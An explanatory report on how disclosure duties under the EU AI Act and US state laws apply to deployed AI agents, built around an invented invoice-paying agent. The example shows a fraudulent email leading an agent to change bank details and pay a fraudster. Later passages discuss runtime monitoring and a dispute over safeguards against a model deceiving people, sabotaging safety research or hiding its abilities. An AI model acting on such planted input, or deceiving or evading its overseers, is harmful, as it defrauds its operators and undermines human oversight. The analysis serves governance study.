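# Transparency and disclosure as tools for overseeing deployed AI agents: evidence, limits and alternatives

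## What overseeing a working agent requires, and what can be disclosed

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to process refunds, screen job applications, write code and pay bills, often with nobody watching as they work. Much AI law relies on disclosure. It requires companies to tell people that AI is in use, publish documents about their models, or report incidents. Overseeing an agent means being able to notice what it does, judge it, stop or correct it, and hold someone responsible. Whether disclosure helps anyone do these things is an open question, and it is harder to answer for agents than for chatbots.

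### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Most agents today pair a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software tools. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on agents, describes the usual arrangement. Some tools gather information (e.g., reading an email) and others act on the world (e.g., making a bank transfer). A control program, the harness, gives the model its task and the history so far. The model picks the next tool, the result is added to the history, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task complete.

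The boundary between agents and other AI systems is unclear. Singapore's government framework on agentic AI states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" (quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, 2026), and the European Union's AI Act does not define the term (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, uses four criteria: an agent works with little human input, pursues a broad objective by breaking it into parts, changes things outside the conversation, and copes with vague instructions.

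The most important question for oversight is who stands between the system's output and the harm. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, while an agent can cause harm directly. A chatbot's user reads each answer and can ignore it. There is often no such reader in an operational setting, meaning a use in which the agent acts on systems, records, money or other software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so even the user may be a machine.

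Up to three organisations are involved in developing and using an agent. The model developer trains the model, the provider builds the agent product and puts it on the market, and the deployer puts it to work. One firm can fill all three roles, as in internal deployment, where a developer uses its own models, including unreleased ones. Model developers generally have the most technical expertise, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), while providers and deployers know more about where and how the agent works. Model developers also cannot fully foresee risks that appear only once someone connects the model to particular tools.

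### An invented example

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 2,000 supplier invoices a day. A software provider built the agent on a language model that another firm trained. The agent can open the company's invoice mailbox, search its purchase orders, edit its supplier register and send instructions to its bank.

The company is invented, but Nannini and colleagues list invoice processing among the common uses of agents, which extract data from PDFs, check it against purchase orders, route it for approval and trigger payment. In October 2026 Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which agents start and complete business payments without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026). DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from four UK regulators, describes a five-level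 scale of autonomy. The invoice agent would count as an "operator" on that scale, which means it handles a bounded workflow from end to end once someone has authorised it.

A fraudster emails an invoice that copies a regular supplier's layout but gives a new bank account. The amount matches an open purchase order. The agent reads the invoice, finds the order, changes the account number in the register and sends the money. Five weeks later, the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

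### The four steps of oversight

A person or a piece of software has to *notice* that something may be wrong. This is difficult when each action resembles thousands of legitimate ones, or when the failure is spread over a long run of actions and no single one would reveal it. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment that failed in the second way, in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine for about a month. The agent found suppliers and stocked what people asked for, but it lost money, partly because it kept selling novelty metal cubes below cost.

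Knowing what an agent did is of little use to an overseer who can't judge whether the action was a good one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's run as a path of anywhere from a handful to thousands of steps, in which the significance of each step depends on those before it. For example, a payment to a new account is routine if the supplier confirmed the change by telephone, but alarming if the new account number came from the same email as the invoice.

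The overseer must be able to *intervene* by holding the payment, recalling it, switching the agent off or changing how it handles the next invoice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person who can only watch does not qualify as an overseer. A person whose stop button does not work does not qualify either.

Someone should answer for the loss afterwards. Holding a person responsible usually requires that their conduct contributed to the outcome and that they understood enough about the situation. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, takes these conditions from the philosophical literature. A clerk who approves invoices in batches of several hundred may not meaningfully meet either condition. With three companies involved, each can also blame the others, which the DRCF calls the "many hands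 problem".

In Sterz and colleagues' more formal account, the person overseeing a system needs causal power over it or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the capacity to stay attentive during dull work) and fitting intentions. Noticing and judging depend on knowledge, and intervening depends on causal power. Disclosure supplies knowledge but does not by itself give anyone a working stop button, the authority to press it or a reason to care. A disclosure rule can therefore produce all the information it was meant to produce while the agent keeps running as before.

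### What companies can disclose, and to whom

Companies can disclose four kinds of information about an agent. A *use notice* is a statement to a person that AI is in use or that they are dealing with AI. *Documentation* is material about a model or agent that a company publishes or supplies: system cards (a developer's account of a model and its test results), safety frameworks (a developer's policy for handling severe risks) and instructions for use. An *activity log* is a stored record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, actions and approvals. An *incident report* is a company's account, to an authority or the public, of a specific failure or dangerous event.

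The possible recipients are the user, people whom the agent's actions affect, the deployer, regulators, auditors and the public. Asking whether an agent is "transparent" makes little sense without saying to which of them. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines transparency as a relation, under which a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the extent that its structure can settle the questions that person legitimately has. In the invented case, the unpaid supplier wants to know where its money went, and the company's finance director wants to know which other invoices the agent treated the same way. A regulator might ask whether the same provider's agents have the same weakness at other companies, so one document is unlikely to answer all three questions.

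The appropriate level of detail also differs between developers and end users. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 builders of multi-agent systems at one technology firm. Some wanted detailed traces for developers, and one of them thought end users were better off with summaries.

For the invoice agent, the four kinds of disclosure would look roughly like this:

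| Kind of disclosure | What it would contain | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Use notice | A line on payment emails stating that an AI system processed the invoice | Suppliers' staff, as affected people |
| Documentation | The model developer's system card; the provider's instructions for use | The public (system card); the company, as deployer (instructions); regulators |
| Activity log | Every invoice read, order checked, supplier record changed and payment sent, with any approvals | The provider and the company; an auditor or regulator with a right to see it |
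| Incident report | An account of the fraudulent payment and how it got through | A regulator; sometimes the provider or the public |

### What each would do about the fraudulent invoice

The use notice helps least, because the agent reads a mailbox, edits a register and sends an instruction to a bank rather than addressing a person. The company already knows that it uses an agent. A line at the foot of a payment email would reach a supplier's bookkeeper or, more probably, the bookkeeper's software. Five weeks later, it might help the unpaid supplier work out what kind of mistake had occurred and whom to press about it. The notice would therefore help a little with holding someone responsible, but not with the other three steps. The fraudster would also learn from it that no human was checking.

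Documentation is written before the agent starts work, so it cannot contain anything about this particular invoice. It can still help people to judge, and to intervene in advance. If the provider's instructions for use warn that the agent accepts new bank details from an email, the company can require a telephone call to the supplier before any change takes effect. After a fraud, responsibility depends partly on whether the provider gave that warning and whether the company ignored it. The model developer's system card is less directly relevant, because it describes how the model behaved in the developer's own tests, and the developer may not know that somebody later gave the model the power to edit a supplier register.

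The activity log would hold most of what an investigator would want. It would record the type of action, the input and the output for each step, so a reader could see the false invoice arrive, the account number change and the payment leave. The log might also include the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes to work out what to do before it answers or acts. This text improves performance and gives reviewers something to examine, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that software can generate these records automatically, an advantage over human employees, although agents also work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

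*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains that whoever runs the agent can see all of its inputs and outputs by default, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests that reach its own service. The company's bank would therefore have a record of the payment but not of the email that prompted it. Fuller logs are more informative, but they cost more to keep and analyse and expose more private and commercial data. A log helps with noticing a problem only if a person or program reads it. If that happens within hours, the company may still recover the money. If nobody reads the log until the supplier complains, it can still help with judging what happened, deciding who should pay and preventing a repeat.

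An incident report comes later still, because someone must first notice the failure. It does not help with this payment, but other companies that use the same agent could check their own accounts for the same trick, and a regulator that receives several similar reports could press the provider to correct the product. The report may also create an official record of events before memories fade and contracts are disputed, which helps establish who was responsible.

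### Other tools, and four views of what to require

*Runtime monitoring*, one of several measures that overlap or compete with disclosure, means that software or people check an agent's actions while it works, so that someone can stop it. For example, a monitor might hold every payment to a recently changed account until a member of staff has called the supplier. Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring differs from logging because it can operate without storing anything. It works best for violations of clear rules that software can recognise immediately.

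An *agent identifier* is a mark or credential that shows others which agent is acting and for whom. It resembles a use notice, except that software can read and check it. Billtrust verifies BILL's agent before admitting it to a supplier's payment portal, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026). An identifier would not have raised an alarm in the hypothetical fraud, because the company's genuine agent made the payment, but it would have made the payment easier to trace.

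An *audit* is an examination by a party outside the company that has access to evidence the public does not. *Permission limits* are technical restrictions on what an agent can access or do, whatever it decides. If an invoice agent cannot edit bank details, this fraud fails, however convincing the email is.

People who agree that agents need oversight disagree about which of these the law should demand. Four views recur:

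- **Disclosure first.** Companies should have to disclose more, because accountability and correction begin with information; *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) credits disclosure about automated decisions with exposing bias, improving decisions and letting people contest errors.
- **Direct observation.** Documents about a model reveal too little about what a deployed agent is doing, so rules should secure identifiers, activity logs and runtime monitoring.
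- **Outside verification with enforceable limits.** A company's account of its own agent deserves reliance only if independent auditors can check it and an authority can impose and enforce limits on what the agent does.
- **No new mandates.** Existing law and companies' own interest in avoiding losses already give them reason to control their agents, and further disclosure duties would cost more than they return.

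The choice between these views depends heavily on four factual questions: whether disclosure rules produce usable information and change what companies do, whether people oversee agents better when they can see more, whether an agent's records and stated reasoning are reliable, and whether incident-reporting rules catch the failures agents actually have.

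## What the law now requires to be disclosed about agents

The main AI-specific disclosure duties that affect agents come from the European Union's AI Act and three US state laws, from California, New York and Illinois. None of these laws treats agents as a separate category, so what a company must disclose depends on other facts, such as whether its agent deals with people, what purpose it serves and how much computing power was used to train the underlying model.

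### Notices to people who deal with an agent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This use notice must be clear and accessible, and must reach them no later than the first interaction. Providers may omit it where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A company that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a provider. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

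The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this duty applies to agents. An agent is covered if it can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else while carrying out the task, for example by making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating contracts. Interaction means a two-way exchange, which can take place by email and be as short as one message and one reply. Providers often cannot know in advance who an agent will interact with. The Commission then expects them to build the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

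The Commission also goes beyond the wording of the article, which mentions only that a person is interacting with AI. In its view, an agent should disclose on whose behalf it acts and identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as authorisation or reporting, including when it relies on other agents' output. A provider could contest either point, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

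Agents that deal only with other software fall outside the notice requirement in Article 50(1). The European Commission excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls between AI systems" if nobody intends the output to reach a person. Notice is also unnecessary if a member of staff properly reviews an agent's draft and sends it as the main correspondent, but the possibility of human review is not enough.

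The invoice agent is close to this boundary. Paying an invoice involves no exchange with a person, but if the agent also answers suppliers' questions about late payments, it must identify itself as AI and, on the Commission's reading, name the company it works for. An automatic payment email from a no-reply address is harder to classify, because the Commission requires the capacity for a two-way exchange but also counts AI content that prompts a human response.

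Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. For systems on the market before August 2026, this duty began on 2 December, according to a European Commission press release (2026). The marks help establish where a text or image came from but do not record what an agent did.

### What high-risk systems must record and explain

The Act's most detailed duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, managing workers, assessing people's creditworthiness, education, critical infrastructure or policing. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, or are themselves regulated products, such as some medical devices. An agent that screens job applications clearly falls within Annex III, so it illustrates the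 duties better than the invoice agent.

The provider of the screening agent would have to build it so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime (Article 12). The records must help people identify situations in which the agent may present a risk, and must help the provider and the employer monitor it later. The Act lists the events to record only for remote biometric identification, so it is unclear whether the screening agent's log must include every tool call. Article 12 does not mention reasoning traces. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period (Articles 19 and 26). They do not have to publish these logs or routinely send them to a regulator, but authorities can ask the provider for them.

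Article 13 requires the provider to give the employer instructions for use that cover the agent's intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and how to collect and interpret the logs.

Article 14 makes human oversight a design requirement. The people assigned to oversee the agent must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Of the duties discussed here, those in Article 14 correspond most closely to the four steps of oversight, because they give overseers the power to act as well as information.

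Article 26 turns to the deployer. An employer would have to:

- follow the instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the agent, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities;
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace;
- tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

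The last of these notices can reach people whom Article 50(1) does not cover. A rejected applicant may never have interacted with the screening agent but would still have to be told about it. The European Commission notes that a company can combine the two notices where both apply.

Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database before putting them on the market, and deployers that are public authorities must register their use (Article 49). Much of the database is open to the public, but entries on policing and migration are not. From an entry, a journalist or regulator can learn that an agent exists, who provides it and what it is for, but not what it does from day to day.

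Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it falls to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers will often be the first to identify a serious incident, and they must inform the provider immediately when they do.

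### Later dates, and the agents outside the high-risk rules

Companies do not have to follow these rules for high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. EU legislators said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

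The postponement formally covers only the parts of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them, their providers and their deployers. The rules on registration and serious-incident reporting are elsewhere in the Act, but both depend on the high-risk classification, so they have little practical effect before the same dates.

Some high-risk agents will remain exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, the European Union lets it keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Agent providers often replace the underlying language model, and it is unclear whether every replacement would count as a significant change.

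Many agents will never be classed as high-risk. Annex III lists purposes, and paying suppliers, writing software and processing ordinary refunds are not among them. An agent with access to a company's bank account can therefore fall outside rules that cover a much less powerful program for ranking job applicants. The credit-scoring category does not cover the invoice agent either, because it concerns the creditworthiness of individuals and excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

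A provider can also conclude that a system with an Annex III purpose poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. The provider must document its assessment and register the system, although the European Union has now simplified the registration form. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

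A company that buys a general office agent and puts it to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It could do this with a sentence in the terms of sale, which would leave the company with all of the provider's duties and no right to this help.

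### What model developers must document

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began earlier, on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as a component in many products, as the large language models behind most agents do. Article 53 requires the developer to prepare four things:

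- technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request;
- information that helps providers who build on the model to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- a public summary of the content used for training.

In the invoice example, the second item would go to the software provider that built the agent. The company using the agent would have no equivalent right under the AI Act, because only deployers of high-risk systems are entitled to instructions for use. Anything else it learns about the agent's weaknesses would depend on its contract or on what the developer and provider choose to publish.

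Developers have further duties if their model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires them to test the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter provides a standard form for model documentation. In the safety and security chapter, developers of systemic-risk models commit to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each model before release. The report contains the developer's risk assessment, its mitigations and its reasons for considering the remaining risk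 acceptable. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

Most of this information goes to the regulator rather than the public. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. The AI Office can therefore know much more about a model than the companies that rely on agents built with it.

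Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through direct technical access, which lets it examine the model itself when the developer's paperwork is incomplete or unconvincing. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

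Who supervises an agent in the European Union depends on who built it. The EU has given the AI Office exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model developer. A coding agent sold by the company that developed its model would normally fall into this category. For such agents, the AI Office can request information, conduct on-site inspections and impose fines. The invoice agent comes from a separate software provider, so a national authority would supervise it, while the Commission would supervise its underlying model.

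### The three state laws

US state legislators have concentrated on the companies that train the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it then amended heavily. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

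The California, New York and Illinois laws have much in common. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) stresses how far the first two converge, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring both. All three define a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A company that only connects someone else's model to a mailbox and a bank account is not a frontier developer.

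#### Published frameworks and transparency reports

Illinois and California both require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In Illinois, the framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and responds to incidents. It must also address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. California's requirements are almost identical. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty in either state, which gives the framework more force than an ordinary company policy.

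Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without exposing what they are protecting.

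The intended uses and restrictions are the disclosures most likely to help the invoice company. If the developer advised against giving the model unsupervised control of payments, the company or its provider could act on that advice. But the laws don't require such specific guidance, and the risk assessments they do require deal with far larger harms. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent that stole from the company on its own would not meet this threshold unless the sums were enormous.

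#### Reports on internal use and incidents

Developers must produce a transparency report when they release a model, but not for a model they use only inside the company. California and Illinois separately require large developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In Illinois these summaries are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them. The summaries give the state some information about systems that the public may not know exist, but the developer still performs the assessments and writes the summaries.

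Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident", a category limited mainly to physical harm and catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days, whereas New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois keeps individual reports out of public records, but from 2029 the responsible agency must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual report on them.

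| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect from** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| **Authority receiving incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| **Usual incident deadline** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
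| **Maximum civil penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |

#### What Illinois adds

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they complied with the framework and reporting requirements. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies centre, sees the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set in which California covers transparency, New York combines incident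 reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit.

From 2027, Illinois also requires large developers to file an annual "disclosure statement" listing the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. The statement contains nothing about what a model can do or how it behaves, but it could help an official reach the right person after an incident. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

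State attorneys general enforce the main duties in these laws. Illinois expressly bars private lawsuits under its act, so neither the invoice company nor its unpaid supplier could use it to obtain documents or recover money.

### The Senate's disclosure bill

Congress has not enacted a comparable federal law. On 24 September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced a bipartisan AI transparency bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. In an earlier letter, published by Senator Britt's office, the same four senators called for public disclosure of developments in model security and user safety. They argued that outside evaluators need this information to assess risks,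 and that it helps organisations and consumers make informed decisions.

Another federal proposal, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would also rely on the Federal Trade Commission. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, developers who build on a covered model would have to link to the original model's disclosures. This could help the invoice company find out which model its agent uses, but the disclosures would still describe the model rather than the agent's work in the accounts department. Other bills in Congress would go beyond disclosure to require audits or government approval.

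### Which duties reach the invoice agent

The table applies the main duties to the invoice agent described earlier, assuming that the company operates in the EU and that the underlying model is large enough to qualify as both a systemic-risk and a frontier model. The activity log would contain most of the evidence about the fraudulent payment. The AI Act and the state laws require such a log only for high-risk systems, so the invoice company doesn't have to keep one, though it may well do so.

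| Duty | Who discloses | Who receives it | Timing | Does it reach the invoice agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of interaction with AI (EU, Article 50(1)) | Provider | People who deal with the agent | Since August 2026; by the first interaction | Only where it interacts with staff or suppliers |
| Activity logs (EU, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer keep them | Provider and deployer; authorities on request | From December 2027 or August 2028; kept for at least six months | No, because it is not high-risk |
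| Instructions for use (EU, Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | From December 2027 or August 2028; supplied with the system | No |
| Notices to workers and people subject to decisions (EU, Article 26) | Deployer | Workers, their representatives and affected people | From December 2027 or August 2028; before workplace use for workers | No |
| Registration (EU, Article 49) | Provider; public-authority deployers | EU database, partly public | In practice from December 2027; before market release or use | No |
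| Serious-incident reports (EU, Article 73) | Provider | National authority | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028; within 2 to 15 days | No |
| Model documentation (EU, Article 53) | Model developer | Agent providers; AI Office and national authorities on request; public for the training summary | Since August 2025, later for older models | Indirectly, through information given to the agent's provider |
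| Systemic-risk reports (EU, Article 55 and Code of Practice) | Developer of a systemic-risk model | AI Office; sometimes the public in summary | Model report before release; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Indirectly, because they concern the model |
| Risk frameworks and transparency reports (US states) | Frontier developer, with fuller duties for large ones | Public | Framework reviewed yearly; report at each model release | Indirectly, through stated uses and restrictions |
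| Internal-use summaries (California and Illinois) | Large frontier developer | State agency, in confidence | Usually every three months | No |
| Critical safety incident reports (US states) | Frontier developer | State authority | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | No, because the harm is too small |
| Compliance audit (Illinois) | Large frontier developer, using an independent auditor | Public and state authorities, with redactions | Yearly from 2028 | No, because it examines the developer's compliance |

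## The case for disclosure first

Supporters of a disclosure-first approach want governments to obtain information from AI companies before deciding what else to require of them. The fullest statement of this view is *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned in September 2024 after vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Its "trust but verify" approach relies on developers' expertise about their own technology while letting others check their claims.

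The report endorses no particular bill, but Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced both SB 1047 and SB 53, used its recommendations to expand SB 53. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), presents the bill as turning voluntary promises by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law, so that all large developers compete on the same terms.

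*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, restates the argument a year after the law passed. It is not an independent endorsement, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the earlier one and contributed to this one. Cuéllar now works at Anthropic.

### Why begin with disclosure

Developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and the case for disclosure starts from this fact. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues illustrates the danger with two older industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The report argues that a company selling a product should not be the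 only one to see the evidence about its risks, but does not accuse AI companies of having motives similar to those of the tobacco and oil companies.

The tobacco case also shows the limits of disclosure. Independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, but the industry still confused the public debate. Bommasani and colleagues therefore call transparency necessary but insufficient, and want independent parties to verify what companies publish.

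Lawmakers face what an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls an "evidence dilemma". If they regulate early, they may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but if they wait for stronger evidence, the harm may arrive before they are ready. The California report gives the early internet as an example of waiting too long. Researchers had warned about weak security years before 1988, when a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. Many of the flaws remained when the internet became a commercial network, and by then they were much harder to remove.

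Disclosure eases the dilemma because it gives lawmakers evidence without committing them to a particular remedy. For example, a legislature might consider requiring a person to approve every large payment an agent makes. The rule might prevent fraud, or clerks might simply approve all the payments without checking them. Reports from companies that have tried it would help the legislature decide.

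Supporters also argue that disclosure is cheap. Developers already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so publishing it costs far less than creating it. Bommasani and colleagues believe that AI companies currently disclose so little that they could publish much more before seriously harming other interests:

- Developers can describe risks in general terms without revealing specific vulnerabilities.
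- Competitors often know a supposed trade secret already, and developers can give the government information that is too sensitive to publish.
- US courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is factual and uncontroversial. A list of the tests a developer ran fits that description better than its opinion of how dangerous a model is.

Disclosure rules are also easy to adapt. SB 53 lets each large developer design its own safety practices, so the practices can change with the technology without a new law. But this also lets a developer promise very little.

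Finally, disclosure provides evidence on which stricter rules can be based. If published safety practices turn out to be weak, lawmakers know what to tighten and regulators know where to send their limited staff. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says it should not be the last.

This part of the argument depends on lawmakers remaining free to take the next step. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* (2026) also calls for transparency and independent oversight. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wants Congress to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. Congress could still add requirements later, and OpenAI proposes a stronger federal body for testing models, but California could no longer add to its own law. Bommasani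 and colleagues describe a similar problem with tobacco, where weaker federal regulation overrode states' attempts to respond more forcefully.

### How a published document could lead to oversight

Supporters describe three ways in which publication could lead somebody to act.

*Outside experts find errors.* Bommasani and colleagues often prefer publication to confidential reports because journalists, academics and civil society groups tend to identify technological harms before governments do. If the developer behind the invoice agent published its tests for fraudulent emails, a security researcher might notice that no test involved a change of bank details. The agent's provider could then add a check. Because different models often share the same weaknesses, the finding might help other companies too. But experts need enough detail to find the gap, and they often need permission to run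 their own tests. Some developers' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, so the California report also recommends legal protection for researchers.

*Customers and investors react.* If safety practices are public and verified, careful developers can win business and careless ones attract scrutiny. The California report calls this a "race to the top". *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission specify which AI risks and incidents companies must report to investors under its existing rules. Its examples of incidents include systematic model failures and errors that a company must put right for many customers. This approach could cover companies that use agents as well as those that train models. It would still miss most small failures, such as one supplier waiting five weeks for a payment,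 because investors care about losses large enough to affect the company.

*Authorities can enforce a published promise.* The civil penalties in SB 53 give a voluntary safety policy legal force. Employees are often best placed to know whether a company has followed its policy, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that releasing a model in breach of that policy may not break any law, which can leave a whistleblower without protection. As Wiener presented it in July 2025, SB 53 would protect employees and contractors who reveal violations of the act.

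### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model designed to work as a coding agent. The release tested whether a published promise can constrain a developer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy. In the framework, OpenAI promises to put safeguards in place before it releases a model with a "high" rating (Fortune, 2026).

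OpenAI had introduced safeguards against people misusing the model, including automated monitoring and restrictions on suspicious accounts. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI lacked safeguards to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after the release. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore state law.

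OpenAI replied that it had complied. In its view, the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed.

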